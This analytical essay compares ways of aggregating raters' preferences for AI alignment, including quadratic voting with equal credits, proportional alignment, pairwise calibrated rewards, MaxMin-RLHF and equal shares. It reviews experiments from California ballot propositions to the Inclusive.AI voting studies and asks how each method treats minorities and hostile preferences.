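Interference also gives raters a reason to spend credits in ways that don't match their preferences. If votes about length move thousands of other scores and votes about disability move only a few, a rater who understood this might spend credits on length to influence answers she cares about for other reasons. Few raters could work this out, but the developer's staff or a well-organised interest group with access to a similar model could.

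Voting on a short list of written rules would avoid most of these problems. Voters could see the whole list before allocating any of their budget, and each rule would pass or fail separately. The developer would still have to train the model to follow the winning rules, and each rule's margin of victory would affect training only if the developer chose to use it.

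## What a budget does and does not do for minorities

A personal budget can let a small group win the question that matters most to it, as the rater with the disability did against four others, but only if the other raters care less about that question. An equal budget does not guarantee other protections that minorities often want. One is influence in proportion to numbers, so that a fifth of the raters shape about a fifth of the model's behaviour. Another is making the least satisfied person or group as satisfied as possible. A third is a fixed limit on how much anyone can lose.

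### More opponents, or more to defend

In the five-rater example, the rater with the disability values question one (disability) at 7 and question two (length) at 1, while her four opponents each value them at 1 and 7. She wins question one by 9.9 votes to 5.7.

Against eight such opponents, she loses it by 11.3 votes to 9.9. She can't prevent this, since all 100 of her credits would buy only 10 votes. The result is correct by the standard of utilitarian welfare, because the eight have a combined 8 at stake and she has 7. But she now loses both questions.

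A minority can also lose when it has more at stake. Suppose the lone rater values both questions at 7 and her six opponents have the same values as before. She casts 7.1 votes on each question. She loses question one to their combined 8.5 votes, even though she has 7 at stake and they have 6 in total. She also loses question two, on length, where they cast 59.4. If she had cared as little about length as in the original example, she would have cast 9.9 votes on question one and won it. She could also win question one by predicting that she will lose question two and spending her whole budget on question one, so the result depends on how well she predicts other people's votes.

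Posner and Weyl (2015) write in *Voting Squared* that quadratic voting solves the tyranny of the majority. They object that democracy lets majorities win even when their interests are weaker than the minority's. Under their proposal, people buy votes with money, so the lone rater would spend more in total than any of her opponents and win question one by a ratio of 7 to 6. With equal credits she can't do this, so their claim doesn't carry over.

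The problem gets worse when a minority has many questions to defend. Suppose there are 25 separate questions about disability, covering medication, work, travel and so on. The rater with the disability values each at 7, while her original four opponents value each at 1 and still value the length question at 7. If she spends according to her values, she has 2 votes on each disability question and they have a combined 4.7, so she loses all 25, even though she has more at stake on each than the four of them combined. She could win four of the questions by abandoning the other 21.

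A very small minority can win only if the majority is almost indifferent. In a panel of 40, a lone rater who puts all her credits on one question wins only if the other 39 cast fewer than 0.26 votes each against her, which takes less than 0.07 of a credit. If the other 39 divided their credits equally among all the questions, she would win only if the ballot had more than 1,500 questions.

The table shows how much value the lone rater would get under each kind of protection.

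| | One against four | One against eight | Values of 7 and 7, against six |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal budget, spent according to values | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Influence in proportion to numbers | 1.6 | 0.9 | 2 |
| Highest possible floor | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Highest total with nobody worse off than under coin tosses | 7 | 4 | 7 |

The second row assumes that the model follows her preference on each question with a frequency equal to her share of the group. In the third row, she gets her way on question one and her opponents get theirs on question two, so everyone ends up with 7. The last row is one of the limits on harm that Wojtowicz and colleagues propose. The budget is better for her than proportional influence when she has few opponents and worse when she has many, because under the budget she either wins a question outright or loses it.

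### Influence in proportion to numbers

An equal budget gives a fifth of the raters a fifth of the credits, but not a fifth of the results. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* aims for proportional results with a method called population-proportional alignment, which tries to roughly match how often the model gives each response to the share of raters who like it best.

Picking a rater at random and using her favourite would do this exactly. Win rates alone aren't enough to work out how many people like each response best, but they set an upper limit. If only 40% of people prefer red to blue, at most 40% can like red best. The method takes each response's lowest win rate against any other response as its limit, and makes the model's probabilities proportional to these limits.

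In the earlier colour example, where two people like red best and three like blue best, the limits are 40% for red, 60% for blue and zero for green, since everyone prefers red to green. These limits add up to 100%, so the model answers "red" 40% of the time and "blue" 60%, matching the share of people who like each colour best. With more responses, the limits can add up to more than 100%, which weakens the guarantee.

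This kind of proportionality conflicts with majority rule. A rule that always picks the Condorcet winner would choose "blue" every time and leave the people who prefer red with nothing. Adjusting a parameter moves the method gradually from one aim to the other. The method also limits what a group can gain by misreporting. A fifth of the raters could never push their favourite above 60%. This limit is loose, and the gains in practice were much smaller.

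The first experiment used 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. People preferred the films picked by standard reward training to a random film 78% of the time, but some groups' favourites had no chance of being picked. The proportional method gave every film at least 49% of its fair share, but people preferred its picks to a random film 60% of the time. At an intermediate setting, a group that misreported its preferences gained less than 0.001 in probability on average, compared with 0.061 under standard training.

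The results with a language model, Qwen2.5-3B, were more mixed. On questions about ten colours with 1,000 simulated raters, the proportional method gave the worst-served group only 9% of its fair share, compared with zero under DPO. In a larger test, where GPT-4.1 supplied the comparisons, the worst-served group's portion rose from 38% to 50% of its fair share when groups differed over style, but only from 13% to 14% when they differed over expertise.

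Population-proportional alignment uses only people's first choices. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) applies proportionality to every pair of responses. The method trains several reward functions and gives each a weight. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair, the functions that favour a response have a total weight equal to the share of raters who prefer it. The five raters would need two functions, one for the four with a weight of 80% and one for the rater with the disability with a weight of 20%.

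The developer then trains a language model on each function. The developer can show users answers from all the models, draw one at random according to the weights, or let users choose. If users can choose, the rater with the disability gets the answers she prefers on both questions, however many people disagree with her. That works well for the length of her own answers, but it helps her less on question one if she also cares what the assistant tells other people about her disability.

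The method doesn't need to know who gave which label. It trains the first reward model to match the share of raters on each side, instead of the majority's choice. It then trains each further model on the remaining error and readjusts the weights. Halpern and colleagues tested sets of up to eight reward models, built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, on four datasets. Three used human ratings, and the fourth used scores from other models. On new prompts, two to four reward models were enough to match the raters' split better than any single reward that picks a definite winner for each pair. The gains levelled off at about six.

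A reward that must pick a definite winner is a lenient benchmark. When raters split 70 to 30, it is off by 30 percentage points, whereas a Bradley–Terry reward can predict the 70%. The separate models matter more in the next step, training, because a single reward would amplify the majority's views. Halpern and colleagues call this "preference collapse" in their survey.

Some reward functions in a calibrated set could reflect extreme views. The 2025 paper proves that a developer can drop functions that disagree with raters far more often than necessary, with only a limited loss of calibration. But this test measures only how uncommon a view is. Among the five raters, the majority's function disagrees with a randomly chosen rater 20% of the time, and the other function disagrees 80% of the time. If the developer set the cutoff at three times the lowest possible disagreement, or 60%, they would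 drop the only function that represents the rater with the disability.

### A floor for the worst-off

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known attempt to train for a floor on each group's expected reward. It first sorts raters into a chosen number of groups, each with its own reward model. To do this, it assigns each rater to the reward model that best predicts her choices, retrains each reward model on its own raters, and repeats until the groups stop changing. It then trains the language model, at every step finding the group with the lowest expected reward and adjusting the language model in that group's favour.

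The first test used GPT-2 and film reviews. Of the simulated raters, a majority of 80% wanted positive reviews and the other 20% wanted short ones. Standard training made the reviews positive but longer than the minority wanted, while the new method made them positive and short. These two preferences are compatible, so the test didn't require either group to compromise.

A larger test used GPT-4 to simulate groups of raters with opposing preferences. Chakraborty and colleagues trained a single reward model on different mixtures of two groups' preferences and measured how often it correctly predicted each group's choices.

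| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 1 | 67% | 70% |
| 2 to 1 | 73% | 49% |
| 6 to 1 | 72% | 45% |
| 10 to 1 | 72% | 42% |

Even when the majority outnumbered the minority by only two to one, the reward model predicted the minority's choices no better than chance, and at ten to one it was wrong more often than right.

They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Tulu 2, and compared its answers with those of the original model. For the same two groups, the minority preferred the trained model's answers 45% of the time after standard training on the ten-to-one mixture and 60% of the time after MaxMin training. The majority's figure also rose, from 55% to 57.5%. However, the paper describes the MaxMin data as evenly split between the groups, so a fairer comparison is standard training on an even mixture, which gave the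 minority 52%. On that comparison, MaxMin training gained the minority only 2 and 3 points in the other two pairs of groups. The test used 50 prompts, too few to be confident about differences of that size, and GPT-4 both simulated the raters and judged the answers.

Under a floor, one person counts as much as forty, so the lone rater in the earlier table keeps her 7 however many people oppose her. But a group that gets almost nothing from any response would determine how the model behaves, even if everyone else had to give up a great deal to make that group very slightly happier. Raters can also exploit a floor by pretending to be worse off than they are, as in the earlier example about detail and warnings.

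### Paying only for what wins

Under quadratic voting, raters lose the credits they spend on questions they lose. The rater with values of 7 and 7 lost both questions, so she wasted all her credits in this way. The method of equal shares, a rule for dividing public money among projects, charges voters only for projects that win. It works as follows:

1. Divide the total budget equally among the voters.
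2. For each project that its supporters can jointly afford, split the cost among them in proportion to how strongly they support it. Anyone who can't afford her part pays whatever she has left.
3. Fund the project with the lowest price per unit of support, and deduct the payments.
4. Repeat until no remaining project has supporters who can pay for it.

A developer could use the same steps to choose written rules for a model. Suppose there is room for five rules, each rule costs one credit, and each of the five raters gets one credit. Four raters support the same five rules about length, and the fifth supports only a rule about disability. In a simple vote, all five length rules beat the disability rule by four votes to one. Under equal shares, the four raters each pay a quarter of a credit per length rule and run out after four rules, and the fifth rater buys the disability rule with her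 credit.

The protection is proportional to the group's size, so it also disappears if the group is too small. If one rater faces eight opponents and the list has room for five rules, each rater gets five ninths of a credit. That is too little for the lone rater to add a rule on her own, which takes one credit. She would have a full credit only if the list had room for nine rules.

The Swiss city of Aarau used the method of equal shares in 2023 to distribute 50,000 Swiss francs. Pournaras (2025) describes the results in *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience*. Each of the 1,703 voters divided 10 points among at least three of 33 projects. The city funded 17 projects, whereas the usual method of choosing the most popular ones until the money ran out would have funded seven. Equal shares did not fund the third and sixth most popular projects, which were expensive, and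 funded 12 cheaper ones instead. Funding more projects doesn't in itself make people better off, since small projects may do less, but the winning projects also satisfied the preferences of 75% of citizens, compared with 50% under the usual method.

Pournaras, who advocates the method, also reports that more citizens preferred it and considered it fair after voting than before. But 3,593 people answered the survey before the vote and only 808 answered the one afterwards, and those who dropped out may have liked the process less.

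Equal shares suits a list of rules that can all apply at once. It is harder to use when raters want opposite answers to the same question, as the five raters do. In its basic form, it also gives raters no way to vote against a rule, so the fifth rater could buy one that the other four hated.

### When the intense preference is a hostile one

The votes in the five-rater example would be the same if the lone rater had no disability and wanted the assistant to mock people who have one. If her preference had a strength of 7 and the four others each objected with a strength of 1, she would win by 9.9 votes to 5.7. She would lose if one of the four had the disability and cared about question one as much as she does, because the votes against mockery would rise to 14.1. But two hostile raters would still defeat one rater with the disability and two mild objectors, by 19.8 votes to 12.7. Adding up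 the preference strengths instead would also favour the hostile side, by 14 to 9.

The economist Tyler Cowen makes a broader version of this objection in Marginal Revolution's *My thoughts on quadratic voting and politics as education* (2015). He was responding to a paper by Lalley and Weyl that uses the example of a minority winning the right to same-sex marriage by buying votes. Cowen supports same-sex marriage but is, on balance, wary of intense minorities, and he asks whether Lalley and Weyl would have opened with the anti-abortion movement as their example. He expects a market for votes to help such groups recruit and raise money. He thinks politics should encourage people to form more reasonable preferences, and that requiring groups to persuade a majority does this better than letting them buy votes.

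The legal scholar Eric Posner, in *Tyler Cowen on quadratic voting*, replies that minorities with no hope of winning a vote turn to strikes, boycotts and civil disobedience. He adds that votes quickly become expensive, so persuasion remains worthwhile. On whether the voting rule would make people more extreme, he says there are no good theories of how preferences change. He also points out that nearly everyone feels strongly about something.

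These replies are reasonable arguments for listening to intense minorities in general, but they don't justify counting a wish to hurt someone. Posner also says that quadratic voting partly compensates the majority, which is true when people pay for votes with money. With equal credits, the majority's only compensation is that the minority has fewer votes left for other questions, such as how long answers should be, and a person who becomes the target of mockery gains little from shorter answers.

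The alternatives handle hostility no better. A floor treats a hostile rater as the worst-off person whenever she doesn't get her way. If one rater in five is hostile, proportional influence lets hostile raters determine a fifth of the answers. Dropping uncommon reward functions would remove hostile views only while they were rare, and would also remove harmless minority views.

The usual solution is to protect some interests from the vote. A developer could rule out answers that demean people for a disability and let raters spend credits only on the remaining answers. This would limit the harm to the rater with the disability, however few raters share it and however she spends her credits.

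Someone then has to decide which interests to protect. Posner and Weyl consider court-enforced rights a crude tool for this reason. Judges don't know how much people on each side of a case care, so they rely on intuition or weak evidence. Liberal and conservative judges agree that minorities need protection but disagree about which ones. They also tend to serve the interests of the governments that appointed them, and protect minorities mainly because judges stay in office after those governments fall.

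A developer's staff would lack the same information, and usually a judge's independence too. That is a reason not to settle every dispute through fixed rules, but the case against mocking disabled people hardly depends on measuring how much the mockers would enjoy it. Decisions are harder when both sides claim that the answer harms them. Halpern and colleagues suggest that a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer on highly contested subjects, but warn that apparently neutral wording can hide a bias and that too many refusals make a model less useful. Removing a question from the ballot also prevents a minority from using its credits to challenge the developer's answer.

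### Who is in the sample

A budget can only help a minority if some of its members are raters. If 1% of the population has a particular disability, a randomly chosen panel of 40 has a 67% chance of including nobody who has it. The other raters might still vote with that group in mind, but they probably wouldn't spend most of their credits on its concerns.

Ali, Zhao and colleagues show in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* that it matters who does the rating. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person rated five responses to prompts related to gender, on five qualities such as toxicity and helpfulness. At least two people rated every response, and they disagreed in about 85% of cases.

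Some of the disagreement followed demographic lines. In a statistical model that accounted for several characteristics at once, men rated responses 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did. People aged 51 to 60 rated them about 41% less helpful than the youngest adults did.

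These differences slightly affected models trained on the ratings. Models trained on women's ratings scored 3.4 percentage points better on toxicity than those trained on men's. On emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' and conservatives' ratings differed by 5.0 points, and those trained on white and Black participants' ratings differed by 4.7 points. GPT-4o-mini did the scoring, and the standard of emotional awareness it applied may be closer to some groups' than to others'.

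People in the same group also disagreed a great deal. Agreement about toxicity within each group was between 0.33 and 0.44, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A developer therefore can't assume that one woman or one conservative speaks for the rest. Recruiting by demographic group makes it more likely that someone on the panel holds a minority view, and personal credits then let that person show which questions matter to them.

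The method for handling disagreement between raters had a larger effect. Training on every individual rating reduced toxicity by 0.242 on the study's scale, compared with 0.158 when training on the majority's rating and 0.039 when training only on responses that all raters agreed on. Keeping every rating leaves more training examples, which could account for some of this difference. But averaging the ratings, which leaves only one example per response, did nearly as well, reducing toxicity by 0.229. Unlike a majority vote, an average changes when a few people find a response much more toxic than the others do.

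Even this sample, which Ali and colleagues tried to balance, had too few conservatives, older adults and people from gender minorities, and it covered only two wealthy Western countries. A developer could give underrepresented groups extra weight, but would have to give up equal budgets or recruit more people from those groups. Extra credits are a poor substitute for extra people under quadratic voting, because four times the credits give one person only twice the votes.

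## Experiments with people voting on a budget

A personal budget reveals what people care about only if they spend it roughly as the theory assumes. Researchers have tested this in laboratories, in opinion surveys and on real ballot propositions. In two later studies, people used the Inclusive.AI platform to vote with credits on how an AI model should behave.

### Votes, ratings and donations

Casella, Gelman and Palfrey ran an early laboratory test of storable votes, which let people save votes from one decision and cast them on another. *An Experimental Study of Storable Votes* found that participants cast more votes on the decisions that mattered more to them, although they didn't follow the exact strategy that theory recommends. The group's gains were still very close to the theoretical prediction, so people can apparently get most of the benefit without following that strategy exactly.

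In laboratory experiments, the experimenter usually decides what each outcome is worth to each participant, but real raters have to work out their own priorities. In *Quadratic Voting in the Wild* (2017), David Quarfoot and colleagues studied such priorities with an opinion survey. They randomly gave respondents either credits to spend on policy proposals or a Likert scale, with answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Respondents using a Likert scale can answer strongly on every proposal, and their answers tend to cluster at the ends of the scale. The credits spread answers out more and gave a clearer picture of the respondents who cared most. But respondents needed some teaching to use the format, and Casella and Sanchez note that surveys of this kind relied on proprietary software and a training video.

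In one experiment from a 2021 study of quadratic voting as a survey method, Ti-Chung Cheng and colleagues asked people about social causes and also gave them a chance to donate money to charities working on those causes. Answers in credits matched the donations better than Likert answers did, provided that people had enough credits. Part of this advantage may come from the format, since dividing money among charities is much like dividing credits among causes. The result is still the best evidence that credits measure something people will act on. Neither survey was used to make a decision, so the experiment can't show whether a minority would win more often with credits.

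### Four California propositions

Casella and Sanchez applied both storable and quadratic votes to real political questions. In May 2016 they recruited 647 Californians through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. The participants voted on four propositions that campaigners were preparing for the November ballot:

- allowing bilingual classes in public schools
- making state police report undocumented immigrants to the federal authorities
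- lengthening the time teachers must work before they get tenure
- requiring a public vote on infrastructure projects that cost more than $2 billion

Participants first cast an ordinary vote on each of four propositions, then divided 100 points among them according to importance. The researchers then randomly split the participants into two groups. One group got a single bonus vote to add to any proposition. The other used a simplified form of quadratic voting with no credits to count. Each person in that second group picked a colour, which determined the number and weight of their votes. To give the votes a small real stake, the researchers promised $250 to an organisation that supported any proposition that passed.

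| Colour | Number of votes | Weight of each vote | Weight that 4 credits would buy at the exact quadratic price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blue | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Green | 3 | 1.2 | 1.15 |
| Yellow | 2 | 1.5 | 1.41 |
| Red | 1 | 2 | 2 |

In the bonus group, 74% of people added their extra vote to the proposition they had given the most points, as they should in theory. People in the quadratic group concentrated their votes too much. Forty percent of them chose the single red vote, although only 24% should have, based on their own points.

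Choosing red by mistake makes a person's votes much less useful to them. Suppose someone gives the four propositions 40, 30, 20 and 10 points and thinks a vote is equally likely to decide any of them. Multiplying the weight of each vote by the points for that proposition and adding the results gives 108 for green, 105 for yellow, 100 for blue and 80 for red. Red is the best choice only for people who give their top proposition more than three times as many points as the next one.

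Some of the people who chose red may have had a good reason to, because the immigration proposition attracted the most red votes and was also the closest contest, where a vote was more likely to matter. But people also gave it the most points, so it is hard to tell whether they chose red strategically or because they felt strongly.

Neither kind of budget changed any result. In the quadratic group, the immigration proposition failed by 136 to 130 in the ordinary vote and by 124.6 to 124.4 in the quadratic vote.

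Casella and Sanchez estimated how often a budget could change a result by building 10,000 artificial electorates from each group, drawing members at random with replacement. They measured welfare by the points on the winning side, on a scale where deciding by coin toss scores 0% and the best possible results score 100%. They tried four assumptions about how people spend their votes, ranging from participants' actual choices to the best choices in theory.

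| | Bonus vote | Quadratic votes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Electorates with at least one minority win | 35% | 30% |
| Welfare under majority voting in the same electorates | 71% | 94% |
| Welfare with the budget | 85% | 98% |

These figures are averages over the four assumptions. Majority voting happened to work much better in the quadratic group, which left less room for improvement there. When the researchers pooled the two groups and simulated both systems on the same people, a minority won in 34% of electorates with quadratic votes and 18% with the bonus vote. Average welfare was higher with a budget than under majority voting in every comparison, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

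With the choices people actually made, welfare fell in 36% of the electorates in which quadratic voting gave a minority at least one win, and in 28% of those in which the bonus vote did.

A minority in these simulations can be 49% of the voters. Many of the reversals probably occurred in contests as close as the one on immigration, where a few heavy votes are enough to change the result. The reversals are therefore weak evidence about whether one rater in five could overturn a comfortable majority, as the rater with the disability did in the five-rater example.

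Casella and Sanchez also found that quadratic votes worked better when everyone had an ordinary vote on each proposition as well, because the ordinary votes offset people's tendency to overuse heavily weighted votes. A developer could copy this by giving raters one vote on every question and letting them buy more with credits.

### Colorado's spending bills

In 2019, Democrats in the Colorado House of Representatives used quadratic voting to rank more than 100 spending bills because they had too little money to fund them all. Each member received 100 credits to spend across the bills, and the Equal Pay for Equal Work Act came first with 60 votes.

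The vote showed that busy people can use credits to vote on a long list of bills. But nobody ranked the same bills by an ordinary vote, so we can't tell whether the budget changed the order or helped a minority. Legislators also know one another and routinely exchange support, which makes them more likely than survey respondents to trade votes.

### OpenAI's grants for public input

Inclusive.AI grew out of an OpenAI grant programme. In May 2023 the company invited proposals for democratic ways to decide the rules for AI systems. It received nearly 1,000 applications from 113 countries and awarded ten grants of $100,000 each, according to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024).

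In every session run by one of the other nine teams, a few people felt strongly that it was wrong to stop AI assistants from answering certain questions. Because they were few, majority voting produced rules they strongly disagreed with. A budget is supposed to help groups like this. Several teams also found that opinions changed often, sometimes from one day to the next, so the credits people spend one week may be a poor guide to what they want a month later.

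OpenAI said the programme's experiments were "not (at least for now) intended to be binding for decisions" (quoted in *There's a model for democratizing AI*, an essay critical of the programme). Moats and Ganguly (2025) interviewed some of the teams for *Bringing AI participation down to scale* and found that the projects shared several largely unspoken assumptions. Moats and Ganguly encourage other forms of participation, perhaps from outside the technology industry.

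### A nurse, a CEO and four options

The first Inclusive.AI study took its subject from the call for proposals, OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI*. It asked how varied the people in generated images should be when a user asks only for "a CEO" or "a nurse". Participants saw images that DALL·E, OpenAI's image generator, had produced for the prompt "A nurse helping a CEO". They discussed the subject with a chatbot and then with one another in a forum. Finally, they voted on four options:

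1. Leave the model unchanged.
2. Draw on more information about the user.
3. Track and apply user preferences.
4. Let requests carry specific flags or tags.

Sharma, Kwon and colleagues describe the experiment in *Inclusive.AI*, their report on the grant. They randomly assigned participants to quadratic voting or to a method they call ranked voting. Both methods had people divide tokens (the report's word for credits) among the options, but in ranked voting every vote apparently took one token. Within each method, everyone in some groups received the same number of tokens. In the other groups, 20% of the participants held 80% of the tokens, to imitate the influence of early adopters.

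In a group of 25 with unequal tokens, each of the five early adopters would have 16 times as many tokens as anyone else. Under quadratic voting, 16 times the tokens give only four times the votes. This would reduce the inequality that this part of the experiment was designed to create. If everyone divided their tokens in the same way, the early adopters would cast half of the votes instead of 80%.

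Accounts of the study give different numbers of participants. The grant report lists 183 people, with 102 in the first round and 81 in the second. The project's web page, *Engaging Underserved Populations in Democratic Decision-Making on AI*, gives 235 without a breakdown. A later journal article, *Democratic governance through DAO-based deliberation and voting for inclusive decision making* (Sharma, Potter and colleagues, 2026), analyses 177. These are the same 102 people from the first round, who lived in countries such as Bangladesh, India, Pakistan and Nigeria, and 75 from the second, who were blind and lived in the United States. The grant report's table of token shares covers only the first round.

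In that round, the voting method had a statistically significant effect on how people divided their tokens (p = 0.022). People with quadratic votes put about 15% of their tokens on option two, compared with 27% in the other groups. Whether everyone had equal tokens made no detectable difference (p = 0.63). In the second round, neither the voting method (p = 0.37) nor whether everyone had equal tokens (p = 0.40) had a detectable effect.

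Even the first-round result is hard to interpret, because a token doesn't give the same influence under both methods. Under quadratic voting, someone who likes one option twice as much as another should give it twice the votes, which takes four times the tokens. If every vote takes the same number of tokens, someone with the same preferences who divides tokens in proportion to liking would give it twice the tokens. Both people have the same relative influence on the two options, but their token shares differ. So part of the difference on option two could come from how many tokens each vote takes, with no change in how people influenced the result.

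In theory, people who vote at a flat price should put all their tokens on one option. If everyone in the flat-price group with equal tokens had done so, the share of tokens each person put on option three would have had a standard deviation of about 47 percentage points. It was 20, so most people must have spread their tokens. This removes one of the main objections to a flat price, at least in a vote with little at stake.

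### Which option won

According to the grant report's abstract, different voting arrangements produced different winners, but in the report's table option three has the highest average share in all four groups. The second-round figures in the journal article explain at least part of this discrepancy.

| Voting method and tokens | Round one: option three | Round one: option four | Round two: option three | Round two: option four |
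| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quadratic, equal | 32% | 26% | 28% | 33% |
| Quadratic, 20/80 | 34% | 26% | 32% | 34% |
| Flat, equal | 32% | 21% | 36% | 41% |
| Flat, 20/80 | 30% | 23% | 38% | 22% |

In the second round, option four led in three groups and option three led in the fourth, so the leader differed between groups only among the blind participants. Each of these groups had just 18 to 20 members, and option four's three leads were all 5 points or less. Differences that small could easily arise from who happened to be in which group.

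These averages also give every participant the same weight, so they aren't vote counts. In a 20/80 group, the real result depends heavily on the few people who hold most of the tokens. In the first round's flat-price 20/80 group, option two averaged 28% and option three 30%, so the five early adopters could easily have made option two the winner. In the flat-price groups with equal tokens, the option with the highest average share should have won. That was option three in the first round and option four in the second.

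The study contains little evidence that quadratic voting changed the outcome. With equal tokens, the same option led under both methods in each round. The clearest difference was between the rounds, which involved different people.

The choice of options on the ballot may have mattered more. Sharma and colleagues drew the options from participants' discussions. People in those discussions also asked for several images to choose from, but the ballot did not include this option, so no one could spend credits on it.

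### A presidential debate on video

The second study, *Aligning AI with Public Values*, used the same platform and design with 114 people in the United States, in four groups of 27 to 30. They read GPT-4's account of a six-minute clip from a 2020 presidential debate, discussed it and voted on four ways to change the model.

| Voting method and tokens | Keep the current model | Provide more specific facts | Add a user feedback loop | Analyse speakers' emotions |
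| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quadratic, equal | 8% | 43% | 15% | 26% |
| Quadratic, 20/80 | 12% | 33% | 22% | 31% |
| Flat, equal | 12% | 39% | 19% | 29% |
| Flat, 20/80 | 14% | 40% | 19% | 24% |

Option two (more specific facts) had the highest average share in every group. This is hard to reconcile with the abstract's claim that voting methods significantly influence outcomes.

The paper also argues that early adopters influenced the results, because the gap between the feedback loop and the analysis of emotions was smaller in the 20/80 groups. But the comparison again uses averages that count everyone equally, so it can't show the effect of giving some people more tokens. At most, it could show that people who received more or fewer tokens divided them differently.

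Some of the tokens also seem to have gone unused. In the quadratic group with equal tokens, the shares added up to only 92%, compared with almost 100% in the corresponding flat-price group. In the first round of the image study, they added up to 84% and 90% in the quadratic groups and 93% in both of the others. Unspent tokens don't help a voter, so some people may have found the quadratic price confusing. One participant in the video study clearly understood that the square root reduced the advantage of having more tokens, and liked this. But Republican and independent participants raised concerns about complexity.

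### How fair the vote felt

Both studies mainly measured what people thought of the process. In the image study, people with quadratic votes rated the voting method about 0.4 points fairer on a five-point scale (p = 0.037). They were also more likely to feel the method gave them a voice when everyone had equal tokens.

The clearest result in the video study was that quadratic voting and equal tokens reduced worry about unexpected outcomes. Participants rated how far they agreed that the distribution of voting power would not lead to such an outcome. On average, quadratic voting raised agreement by 0.48 points and equal tokens by 0.40. A further calculation gave an interaction of 1.15 points (p = 0.002), meaning that the two together had a much larger effect than the sum of their separate effects.

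Because the four groups were nearly equal in size, the effects of quadratic voting and equal tokens can be estimated separately. Compared with the flat-price 20/80 group, quadratic voting alone would have lowered the rating by about 0.1 points and equal tokens alone by about 0.2. Together they would have raised it by almost 0.9, so the reassurance seems to have come entirely from the combination.

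Other ratings were less favourable to that combination. *Aligning AI with Public Values* reports average scores for people's opinion of the voting process. The quadratic group with equal tokens had the lowest, at 3.89, and the quadratic group with 20/80 tokens had the highest, at 4.17. The differences are small, and all four groups were fairly satisfied.

The studies' results also conflict. According to the video study's abstract, quadratic voting strengthened people's sense of liberal democracy and political equality. In the image study, people with quadratic votes gave lower ratings for liberal democracy (p = 0.059), participatory democracy (p = 0.044) and civil liberties (p = 0.022). The video study's strong result for political equality, a 0.81-point difference, came from giving everyone equal tokens, which was a separate factor from the voting method.

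Some of these contradictions are probably due to chance. People in the image study gave 23 ratings of the process, so even a factor that had no effect on any of them would produce, on average, about one result with p below 0.05. The questions also came partly from V-Dem, a project that measures how democratic countries are, so it is hard to know what people had in mind when they rated the "judicial constraints on the executive" in an online vote about a chatbot.

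Still, people who find a process fair may be more willing to take part again and accept a result they dislike. OpenAI summarised the finding by writing that people perceive methods as more democratic and fair when the methods show strength of feeling and give everyone an equal say. But people can consider a vote fair even if it ignores what a minority cares about, and they can dislike a vote that protects those concerns.

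### Minorities and the missing comparison

The journal article and the video study both go further, stating that quadratic voting let marginalised people affect design decisions significantly more than one person, one vote would have. Neither experiment included a group that voted by one person, one vote, and neither identified a minority and checked whether it won more often. The image study recruited people whom developers often overlook, but they were the only voters in each round, so they had no larger group to outvote.

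The two Inclusive.AI studies also didn't measure preference intensity separately from the votes, so they can't show whether quadratic votes produced higher welfare. Casella and Sanchez collected importance points before the vote, so they could check whether the winning side cared more, and Cheng and colleagues had donations as a benchmark.

The most important limitation is that each ballot contained a single question. Participants could divide their tokens among four answers, but they couldn't give up influence on one question to gain it on another. That exchange let the rater with the disability win the question about disability by conceding the one about length. The people in the other OpenAI project who strongly opposed restrictions would have gained little from a ballot like this, because they would have had no other question to concede.

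A better test would put many questions on one ballot, record in advance how much each person cares about each, and compare voting on a budget with ordinary voting on the same questions. It would also need real consequences, because people have little reason to exaggerate or collude when the vote changes nothing. The Inclusive.AI studies therefore can't show how well credits would resist either.

### Whether a model learned from the votes

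Neither Inclusive.AI study reports training a model on the votes. An ambiguous sentence in the journal article's discussion lists "training a language model" on people's preferences as part of a first step, but the article's experiment ends with the vote and a survey, and its results include no such model.

The votes would also have been awkward to use as training data. "Track and apply user preferences" describes a product feature, while training a reward model requires judgments about which of two responses is better. "Provide more specific facts" is closer to a usable rule, but a developer would still have to decide which facts count and produce example answers that include them.

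In the image study, one blind participant doubted that developers would do the right thing when it conflicted with commercial needs and deadlines. Some participants in the video study also doubted that their votes would change any model, and the paper suggests government guidelines and audits to make developers comply.

In January 2024, OpenAI announced a "Collective Alignment" team to build a system for collecting public input and encoding it into its models. OpenAI said it would run pilots with the grant teams' prototypes, but did not say in the announcement whether people would vote with credits. Whitfill and Slocum's willingness-to-pay study trained models on the strength of human preferences without giving raters a fixed budget to divide, while Inclusive.AI participants had a budget but no model was trained on their allocations.
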